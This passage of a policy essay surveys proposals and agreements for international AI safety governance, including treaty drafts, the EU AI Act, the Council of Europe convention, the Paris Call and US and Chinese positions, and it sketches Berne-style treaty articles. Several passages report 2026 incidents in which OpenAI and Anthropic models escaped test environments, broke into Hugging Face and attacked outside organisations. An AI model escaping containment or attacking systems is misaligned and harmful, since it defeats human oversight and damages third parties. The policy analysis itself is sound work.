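A government would also weaken its case if it used safety as a pretext for protecting workers. According to *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, many trade measures that governments might use to protect jobs from AI are either illegal or of uncertain legality under current WTO rules.

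No ruling has settled these questions for AI. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, examines the EU's AI Act under the WTO rules on services and technical barriers to trade, and notes that trade scholars had paid little attention to it. A European Parliament report proposes barring models from the EU market if their training did not follow EU copyright rules, wherever it took place. This proposal is closer to the certification plan because it concerns what developers do abroad. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) calls the proposal's compatibility with WTO law an open question.

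Experience with cybersecurity suggests that governments would raise such disputes in committee first. By 2023, members had notified around 80 cybersecurity measures to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, according to slides by Locks (2023). Other members had raised concerns about some of these measures, including market-access requirements for internet-connected products. If a dispute over AI reached a panel, the losing government could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Legal doubts alone would therefore not stop a government determined to keep its ban.

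### What became of the idea

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of the regime within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, but three years later governments have not created the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO).

Other researchers have taken up parts of the plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that an international AI agency had not found compliant. The agreement keeps the plan's export ban but not its import ban. The export ban probably gives more leverage than the import ban over states that want to train their own models, since few companies make such chips.

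*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls for a coalition of democracies that would open their markets only to AI that meets verifiable safety standards, with digital border measures against uncertified AI agents. On this view, export restrictions on chips can only work temporarily, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Such a coalition would be easier to form than a worldwide organisation, but it would exclude China. Chinese companies would then have less reason to seek access, because their government would have had no part in setting the terms.

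### Pausing or capping development

Other proposals would control the training of models before anyone sells them. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, recommends a conditional treaty that would require a pause when the risk becomes unacceptable. Scholefield and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that had set out the idea the year before in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*.

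Under the 2025 version, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a threshold for training and examine models above it at intervals during development. If they judged a model to pose an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure its development paused. Accredited private auditors could check each company's security and risk management. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and would need both the United States and China.

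This design also depends on mutual recognition. Because of secrecy, an institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so institutes in other countries would have to accept its results. China's institute might have to trust an American finding that an American model was safe, and vice versa.

The trigger for a pause is also hard to define. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, points out that evidence of danger is often unclear too. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. A government that did not want to pause its leading company could nearly always dispute the results.

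A fixed cap avoids this argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to ban the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or further training an existing one with more than 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance, and a new international agency could refuse or stop these runs.

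MIRI's proposed cap is very low. Trager and colleagues would require only a licence at the level where MIRI would impose a ban, and the EU's AI Act applies its extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists proposed thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. States negotiating a common minimum would have little expert agreement to start from.

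MIRI's draft would also require members to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth around $500,000 in 2025) to declared sites within 120 days. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack facilities in any state that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. The draft treats even one holdout as a threat to everyone's survival, whereas the Berne members tolerated American reprints for a century.

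The proposed agreement's rules for revision are more flexible than Berne's. Any member can block an amendment to the articles, but a majority of a 15-member council can change the technical thresholds. In an emergency, the agency's director can change them immediately for 30 days. A treaty modelled on Berne could also make its duties hard to amend and its technical thresholds easier to change.

MIRI presents the draft as an illustration and says its writers are not experts in international law. A more developed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds a list of approved AI techniques and a staged path to the final agreement. It acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI. No government has adopted either text.

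Work on pauses and caps has since turned to practical gaps, including how to enforce such agreements and how to end them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) offers a way to assess whether they are enforceable. It defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the level of computing power at which a control stops working because too many people can reach it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a cap would end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed states the conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.

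Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. MIRI would require 12 months' notice and make the departing state give up its large chip clusters. Few governments would accept such terms unless they already thought superintelligence was an immediate danger.

### Trade agreements and the United Nations

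A more modest approach is to add AI rules to trade agreements that governments are already negotiating. In *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, Kushe and Mugdha (2025) consider a global AI treaty improbable because the American, European and Chinese approaches differ so much. They argue that pairs and small groups of countries could try out binding rules first.

In 2020 Australia and Singapore signed the first trade agreement with a separate article on AI. By October 2025 only 2 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements mentioned AI explicitly, and most of the AI clauses only promised cooperation. Kushe and Mugdha propose setting dates for turning these promises into duties. Each agreement would have a committee to update its technical definitions, and members would have to report AI accidents that might affect other members.

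International copyright protection also began with bilateral treaties, and by the 1880s there were enough of them to make a common convention attractive. AI clauses could develop in the same way, but a treaty between Australia and Singapore does little about models from the United States or China.

Several trade agreements already prohibit governments from demanding source code as a condition of market access. A developer could cite such a clause to resist a safety audit, so Kushe and Mugdha want future agreements to specify what information regulators may still require. They also want members to have non-discriminatory access to computing power where possible, which would fit poorly with export bans on chips if one of the partners failed certification.

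The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the certification plan. Both proposals favour common standards, but they treat outsiders very differently. The report criticises export controls and "technological blockades", and argues that all countries should have a fair chance to develop AI and a say in governing it.

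A UN framework would have more legitimacy among states without large AI companies, and it would avoid the charge that rich countries were protecting their lead. But it would offer states less in return for complying, because it would exclude much of the trade leverage that makes certification effective. The World Internet Conference has since included market-access arrangements for foreign AI services in its 2026 index of national governance, so it does not object to every condition on trade.

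### The case against safety treaties

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but would be foolish to accept binding limits, because it leads in AI and its rivals would use any American restraint to catch up or overtake it. They also consider many of the feared dangers overblown, a view that was easier to defend in January 2025 than after the 2026 incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

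The American lead over China is fairly short, about seven months by Finke's estimate. The United States would quickly lose this lead under a treaty that bound it alone, so the argument is strong against one-sided restraint but weaker against a pause that binds both countries. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

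*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause could last. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. As it catches up, it has less left to learn, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

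Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, which shortens the time available to respond to a secret project. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Joint progress on safety research, if both sides can verify it, extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result gives some support to both sides of the debate over a pause. A pause need not give a rival the lead, but it becomes harder to sustain over time.

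McBride and Thierer also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" means when people within a single country disagree about it. They worry that an international standard could limit speech that the US Constitution protects. These concerns are a good reason to keep political values out of a treaty. A narrow minimum, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, would require much less agreement. The founders of the Berne Convention faced a similar problem and left most of copyright to national law.

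Their objection about monitoring is harder to answer. Inspectors can look for the scarce materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require, but checking an AI model may require access to its code and data. McBride and Thierer think companies and governments would refuse, and note that companies had denied the first safety institutes early access. By then the American and British institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but those tests were voluntary and the two governments are close allies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also treats states' willingness to accept monitoring as a key question. It suggests joint safety research might succeed even if stronger controls fail.

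China's mixed record weakens the last objection, that authoritarian states will never keep such agreements. China refused to sign a non-binding text on military AI, but it amended its copyright law after losing to the United States at the WTO. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two governments began talks on AI in September 2026.

Certification depends less on trust than a pause does, because a state can refuse uncertified products without the exporter's consent. Chinese developers that wanted American or European customers would have a reason to comply even if their government disliked the rules. But an import ban could not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model for use in China.

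## What governments have agreed about AI

By December 2026, governments had agreed on one AI treaty, which was not yet in force, and several non-binding declarations. They had not agreed on certification, a pause or a cap on training. The strictest rules for foreign developers came from a domestic law, the European Union's AI Act. The table compares the main texts on three points that matter for an AI safety agreement modelled on the Berne Convention.

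| Text | Minimum safety standard | Rule on foreign developers | Way to deal with holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Broad principles, with flexible duties for private firms | None | Easy terms to attract them |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Detailed duties for the most capable models | Nearly the same duties as EU developers | Fines and loss of market access for companies |
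| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | A request for mandatory testing | None | Open to more signatures |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Promises on evaluation and reporting, without risk limits | None | Companies can sign without their government |
| Singapore's UN proposal, September 2026 | No text yet | No text yet | An invitation to every UN member |

### The Council of Europe convention

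The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 twenty states and the EU had signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China.

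Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2026. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members.

The convention sets a minimum, but a vague one. Each party must adopt measures that protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop or use AI (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 8, for example, requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", and each party decides what is adequate. A judge can easily tell whether a country protects novels for 50 years after the author's death, as the Berne Convention requires, but would struggle to tell whether its oversight of AI is adequate. Both treaties let parties give more protection than the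 minimum.

The negotiators chose wide membership over detailed duties, much as the Berne delegates did in 1884. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with participants in the talks, Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states preferred a modest treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few. The EU could accept this because its own AI Act would be stricter.

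The hardest dispute was over private companies. The EU wanted the duties to cover them unless a state exempted itself. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies, so American negotiators had little authority to make promises about private firms. Britain, Canada and Japan supported the American position.

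Article 3 mostly follows the American position. Each party must address the risks that private companies create, either by applying the convention's main duties to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. Norway and the EU have chosen the main duties, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU declared that it would carry out these duties through the AI Act, so ratifying added little to what companies in Europe already had to do.

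The convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. The United States demanded the flexible duties on companies, but the national security exemption came from EU governments, which insisted that national security was their own responsibility and gave the European Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that countries with poor human rights records, such as China, could not join without accepting limits on their security activities. The Americans gave way when the Europeans refused.

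The American officials were prepared to set a demanding minimum standard to exclude a rival, whereas the founders of the Berne Convention had kept theirs low so that reluctant states would join. A treaty on the dangers of frontier AI could hardly follow the American approach, because it would need China as a member.

Campaign groups objected to both exceptions, arguing that most of the risk to human rights comes from AI that private companies design and use, and that governments could use national security to hide abuses. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exception a "blanket exemption". This is slightly too strong, because Article 3 includes the understanding that exempt activities will comply with international law. However, the convention gives nobody the power to check whether they do.

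The concession on companies persuaded the United States to sign the treaty, but the country probably won't join. Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump "highly unlikely". The flexible wording that the United States insisted on will stay in the treaty even if it never ratifies.

A third exception, which may matter more for AI safety, exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might apply if an AI agent broke out of a test and copied a hospital's patient records. It probably would not apply to a closed laboratory test of whether a model can help design a virus, although a safety treaty would have to cover that kind of test.

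The convention does not cover when a state must admit foreign AI or may refuse it. If B, the lax state in the earlier examples, joins and chooses "other appropriate measures" for its companies, State A gains no right to inspect B's developers and no new power to block their products. Parties will report to a regular conference and are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation. The conference could become more useful over time, since it can consider amendments and discuss how to interpret the treaty, and the first states to ratify will write its rules of procedure.

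### The EU's rules for foreign developers

The EU has gone much further with a domestic law, the AI Act. Article 2 applies the law to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so one in San Francisco or Hangzhou has the same main duties as one in Paris. Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

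This is national treatment of foreign developers without any treaty. The EU didn't need American consent to regulate American companies, and it doesn't check whether the United States regulates European ones. Foreign providers have one extra duty, to appoint a representative in the EU. The Berne Convention bars countries from making copyright depend on a formality like this, but appointing a representative costs a large AI company very little and gives regulators somebody to contact.

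The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the WTO arbitrators in the dispute over music in bars, the Commission does not have to calculate the damage first, which makes its fines more useful against a skipped safety test. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

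The EU AI Act affects companies outside Europe only if they want European customers. A developer that sells only in the United States or China can ignore it. Armed forces can too, because the Act excludes military and national security uses. The Act also places no duty on foreign governments. If a country has no AI regulator, the EU can punish its developers for what they sell in Europe but cannot make that country supervise them at home.

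The Act's research exemption may soon face its first serious test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the models had affected any organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

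Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) covered the inquiry in October, when lawyers were already disputing whether the Act could apply to the two incidents. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

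The Commission could cite Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale. It could also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents reached real computers. The companies could answer that they had meant to keep the tests in a closed environment, and that the exemption would mean little if an accident could cancel it.

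If the companies' reading is right, the strictest law on frontier AI does not cover some of the most alarming incidents so far. A treaty could avoid this problem by stating whether its duties begin when a company trains a model, first tests it, or offers it to customers.

### Declarations in New York and Paris

The summer's incidents also led to two political declarations. Finland and Norway published the first at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026, with the leaders or foreign ministers of 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It says governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also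 says UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and help with verification, which is how states check that others keep an agreement.

The early supporters included Germany and six countries outside Europe: Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Four days later the number of countries had risen to 26, without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

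The declaration asks companies for "mandatory" testing but does not commit any government to pass a law. Some coverage made it sound stronger. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a call for binding government oversight.

The second declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November, has fewer signatories, but the companies that build the models also signed it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, counted six countries and ten companies. Both accounts date from 10 November. The declaration was open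 to further signatures, which might explain why the Dutch list has more countries but not why it has fewer companies.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that people can compare them. Governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and maintain ways to shut models down.

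The promise on shutdowns explicitly includes training and internal use, so on this point the Paris Call goes beyond the Council of Europe convention, which mostly leaves out research. It also avoids the argument over the AI Act's exemption. But a company that broke the promise would face no penalty under the declaration.

Other promises are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. For open-weight models, they acknowledge the danger of *abliteration* (removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests) but promise no particular safeguard. Governments and companies will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" them share information about incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on the risks a developer may take.

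The closest it comes to a minimum standard is a promise of strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This requires little of developers in a country without such standards, like B. The word "recognized" would let a government adopt another country's standard, which could be a first step towards mutual recognition, but the text doesn't require it to.

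The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted the promises even though their own government had not. American publishers also used the Berne Convention when their government was not a member, but they gained income from it. The AI companies took on duties instead, and they can presumably drop a voluntary promise if a competitor that never signed starts to overtake them.

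### The network of safety institutes

The Paris Call gives part of the technical work to an existing network of national AI safety institutes. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

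The institutes have run joint tests on the same models, in several languages, to find out why different laboratories get different results. Any common minimum standard would depend on this work, because evaluators cannot sensibly rely on each other's results until they know whether a difference comes from the model or from the testers.

The network sets no binding standards and cannot order a company to hand over a model. China was not a founding member, but Chinese research institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center can still help develop tests, but it may resist making them international obligations.

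### Proposals at the United Nations

Five days after the Finnish-Norwegian declaration, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar reports that Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, and gave the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. President Erdogan of Turkey called for a common legal framework at the same assembly.

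Balakrishnan said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies stand to make. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and a way for people to intervene. He also argued that every state, including those without advanced models, should have a meaningful stake in the arrangement.

A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most specific duties to later agreements. The best-known example is the UN climate convention of 1992. Nearly every country joined it, but it set no binding limits on emissions. States negotiated those in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States signed but never ratified.

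The Berne Convention's founders also left some duties for later, but they began with others that courts could apply immediately. The United States and China could both join a framework convention on AI and then refuse every protocol that limited them. Supporters could reply that even an empty framework gives states a permanent place to negotiate, which would help if a serious accident suddenly made governments willing to act. Singapore has not published any draft articles, so its proposal cannot yet be compared with Berne in detail.

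In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework to include all countries and warned that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology. The General Assembly had already created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue in August 2025, but neither can impose duties on states.

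Governments could plausibly agree on a short political framework for AI safety within a year, but a binding treaty with a technical minimum is much less plausible in that time. The Council of Europe began negotiating its AI treaty in 2022, finished the text in 2024 and still had only one ratification in late 2026, although most of the governments involved were friendly.

### The American position

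The Trump administration objects mainly to international bodies with power over AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by such bodies to assert centralised control. The administration argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help China catch up. It prefers to work with allies on supply chains, through the American-led Pax Silica group, and to restrict exports of advanced chips.

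President Trump himself has sounded slightly more open to limits on AI. In early November 2026 he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. In 2025 he proposed using AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons, so he does not reject all international verification.

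These statements are hard to turn into a negotiating position. The first is a condition about relative strength, which a treaty that imposed the same limits on China might satisfy. The second seems to rule out a demanding minimum even if China accepted it. A narrow agreement on a few extreme dangers might fit both, depending on what the president means by "robust".

The United States also has a practical reason to care about international rules. Its companies already have to follow the AI Act when they sell in Europe. An international minimum could let them run one set of tests instead of several, but only if other governments accepted the results and did not add their own requirements.

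### The Chinese position

China's government speaks much more favourably about international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It supports testing systems according to their risk and keeping AI under human control. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' development, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

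In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology and experience with developing countries. President Xi Jinping promoted the organization again that November at a summit of Pacific economies, where he said AI should be a "public good for the international community", according to Reuters.

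Li and Xi emphasise access and cooperation more than limits for developers. That may appeal to countries that worry more about being left behind than about dangerous frontier models. An organisation based in Shanghai would also increase China's influence and make it harder for the United States to justify excluding Chinese companies.

Balakrishnan gave another explanation of China's attitude in a public discussion on 25 September. He said China had missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties as a result, and had "absolutely no intention of missing it again". This is a foreign minister's interpretation, not Chinese policy, but it suggests that Beijing would be very suspicious of a treaty that froze the American lead.

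China, like the EU, already regulates foreign developers without a treaty. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and regulators can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. The measures exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public, which leaves a gap for research similar to the one in the European law.

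The Chinese measures also require AI output to respect "core socialist values". National treatment would allow this, because Chinese companies have to meet the same requirement. On its own, national treatment would let each state apply its political censorship to foreign models, as long as it censored local ones equally. States could still agree on a separate minimum for dangers such as biological weapons, much as the Berne Convention lets governments ban a film while requiring them to protect its copyright.

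### Where Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have endorsed some of the same texts on AI. At the first AI safety summit in November 2023, both joined the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models. In 2024 each supported a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that the other had proposed. None of these texts requires developers to test their models or limits what they may build.

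American and Chinese officials held a first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two countries have come to a common minimum standard. The agreement required little of them, since neither wanted to give up that control, and it included no way to check compliance.

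Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that the United States and China began a new round of talks on AI in September 2026. Late that month, Garekar still described efforts to set up a dialogue as "nascent". An early agreement would probably resemble the nuclear statement more than the AI Act, because the United States opposes robust regulation and China opposes rules that preserve an American lead. Sharing warnings about escaped AI agents might be a realistic start, since both countries have networks to protect and neither would have to slow its own companies.

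## What an AI safety agreement on the Berne pattern would say

The seven treaty articles quoted below are hypothetical. They keep national treatment and minimum standards but change both where AI safety differs from copyright.

### Two meanings of national treatment

Copyright treaties give equal treatment to foreign authors, who are also the people the treaties protect. An AI safety treaty involves both foreign developers, who want to sell their models on the same terms as local companies, and a separate group, the foreign public, who need protection from dangerous models.

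National treatment of developers could read like this:

> Article 1. A member may not impose stricter safety duties on developers from another member than on its own developers of comparable models.

National treatment is a trade rule and adds no safety by itself. It lets a strict state A give models from a lax state B the same tests as its own companies' models, but A could do that without a treaty. B already complies because it tests nobody, and A would still comply if it abolished its tests.

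The rule could make A slightly less safe. A regulator has good reason to examine a model from B more closely if nobody in B supervised its training. Article 1 therefore needs an exception for developers whose home state has not enforced the treaty's minimum. With that exception, the rule is still worth including. It makes it harder for a government to use safety rules to shield its own companies from competition, and exporting states might not join without it.

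National treatment of the public is a different promise:

> Article 2. When a member decides whether a developer may train, test, use or release a model, it must give harm in other members' territory the same weight as harm in its own. People harmed abroad may use its courts and complaint procedures on the same terms as its residents.

Suppose a developer in B trains a model to refuse help with attacks on B's power grid but not on A's. If B's regulator considered only domestic harm, it could approve the model. Article 2 would require the regulator to take an attack on A's grid as seriously as one on B's.

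### Precedents in environmental law

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden already made this promise about pollution in *The Nordic Environmental Protection Convention (and Protocol)* (1974). An authority deciding whether to permit a harmful activity must treat a nuisance in another member country as equal to one at home. People in that country can challenge the permit, appeal and claim compensation on the same terms as local people.

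For example, pulp and paper mills in the Norwegian town of Halden discharged untreated sewage for decades into the Iddefjord, which Norway shares with Sweden, until the fjord's ecosystem collapsed. Under the convention, a Norwegian authority considering a permit for such a mill would have to count damage to Swedish fishing as if it had occurred in Norway. A Swede who expected to be harmed could object before the mill opened.

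The convention also gives governments a role before any harm occurs. Each country appoints a supervisory authority to represent its environmental interests in the others' proceedings. If a project may cause significant nuisance across the border, and local law requires the case to be public, the authority handling the case must send the documents to its foreign counterpart and invite its opinion, and the counterpart can request further technical details. When ministers decide a serious case themselves, either government can demand an opinion from a joint commission, and the ministers must wait for that opinion before deciding.

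An AI treaty could borrow much of this procedure. A's safety institute could read B's assessment of a new model and comment before B approved it. The Nordic protocol requires officials to keep any trade secrets they learn confidential, and AI developers would want at least that much protection.

But the results in the Nordic countries were poor. Buns (2022) argues in *Making a model* that the four governments designed the convention mainly for other countries to copy, because Norway and Sweden were receiving air pollution from Britain and the continent. Six years after the convention took effect in 1976, Nordic environmental officials were not following its principles and generally did not know them. One reason was that their agencies already worked together without it. The convention is therefore good evidence that friendly states will promise equal protection, but it does little to show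 that the promise changes decisions.

In its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law, applies a similar rule to dangerous activities anywhere. Under Article 15, a state may not discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury when it gives people access to its courts. The commentary cites the Nordic convention as a precedent. The wording comes from Article 32 of the UN Watercourses Convention, which lets people harmed across a border bring claims in the country where the harm began.

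These articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly merely took note of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), an account by the lawyer who led the final stage of the work. They also fit AI poorly in one respect, because they cover only harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences", a condition the drafters included to exclude the effects of economic policy. The articles clearly cover a factory that leaks poison, but probably not a model that gives someone instructions for making the same poison, since that harm comes from information and another person's choice. An AI treaty would have to drop this condition.

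Other parts of the 2001 articles fit AI better. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, and many of the dangers people fear from frontier AI are of this kind. They also give states that may suffer the harm a right to take part in managing the risk, but no veto over the activity. Any state with a large AI industry would find a veto unacceptable.

If B does nothing to protect its own citizens from dangerous models, it can do nothing for A's citizens and still treat everyone equally. B could defend this with an argument Britain made in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which the commentary uses to illustrate the gap. The United States claimed damages because Britain had let a shipyard build a warship for the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The tribunal objected that this overlooked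 a government's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The Berne Convention closed the same gap in copyright by requiring minimum standards as well as equal treatment.

### Reversing the minimum

The Berne minimum covers foreign works and leaves domestic ones to domestic law. A literal AI version would make A apply the minimum to models from B, which A already wants to do, and would let B leave its own developers alone. The minimum has to work the other way round:

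> Article 3. Each member must require every developer under its jurisdiction to meet the minimum duties, even if the developer does not offer its model abroad.

This takes more from a state than Berne does, because B would have to pass a law for its own AI companies.

A could try to avoid needing this by relying on its own market. If A is large enough, developers may build one model to its standards and sell it everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports a disagreement about how well this works. One argument is that developers can sell the same model everywhere but supply the full safety documents only in Europe, at little extra cost. Some researchers respond that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mostly requires changes to the model itself, which would benefit users elsewhere too. Even if they are right, a developer that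 never sells in Europe has no reason to make those changes.

Article 3 also needs a rule about which state is responsible. An American company might train a model in a data centre in the Gulf and release it from an office in London. In copyright, the country of origin is usually where a work is first published, but under that rule an AI developer could too easily release its model first wherever suited it.

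Under the International Law Commission's approach, the state where a dangerous activity takes place must control it, and if several states have jurisdiction, each must comply. Developing countries objected to a similar rule in earlier drafts because, after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, they did not want to answer for activities that a foreign multinational controlled and understood better than they did. In 1989 the Commission's expert on the subject proposed making the host state accountable only if it knew of the risk or had the means to know. A later version presumed this knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary. Pemmaraju writes that this change did not meet the developing countries' concerns.

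A country that rents out data centres could make the same objection about AI. It may know how much electricity a customer uses without knowing what the customer is training. A fair rule would therefore put the main duty on the state where the developer makes decisions about training and release. The host country would report very large training runs and stop one if the developer's home state asked. If the home state was not a member, the host would have to enforce all the minimum standards itself. Otherwise a company from a non-member state could train models inside the treaty area without following any of the treaty's rules.

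### What the first minimum could contain

A minimum is easiest to agree on when many states already require it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* shows how little binding law exists. As of July 2026, the twenty jurisdictions had 382 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, but only 85 were binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions, Brazil had 18, and ten jurisdictions had none.

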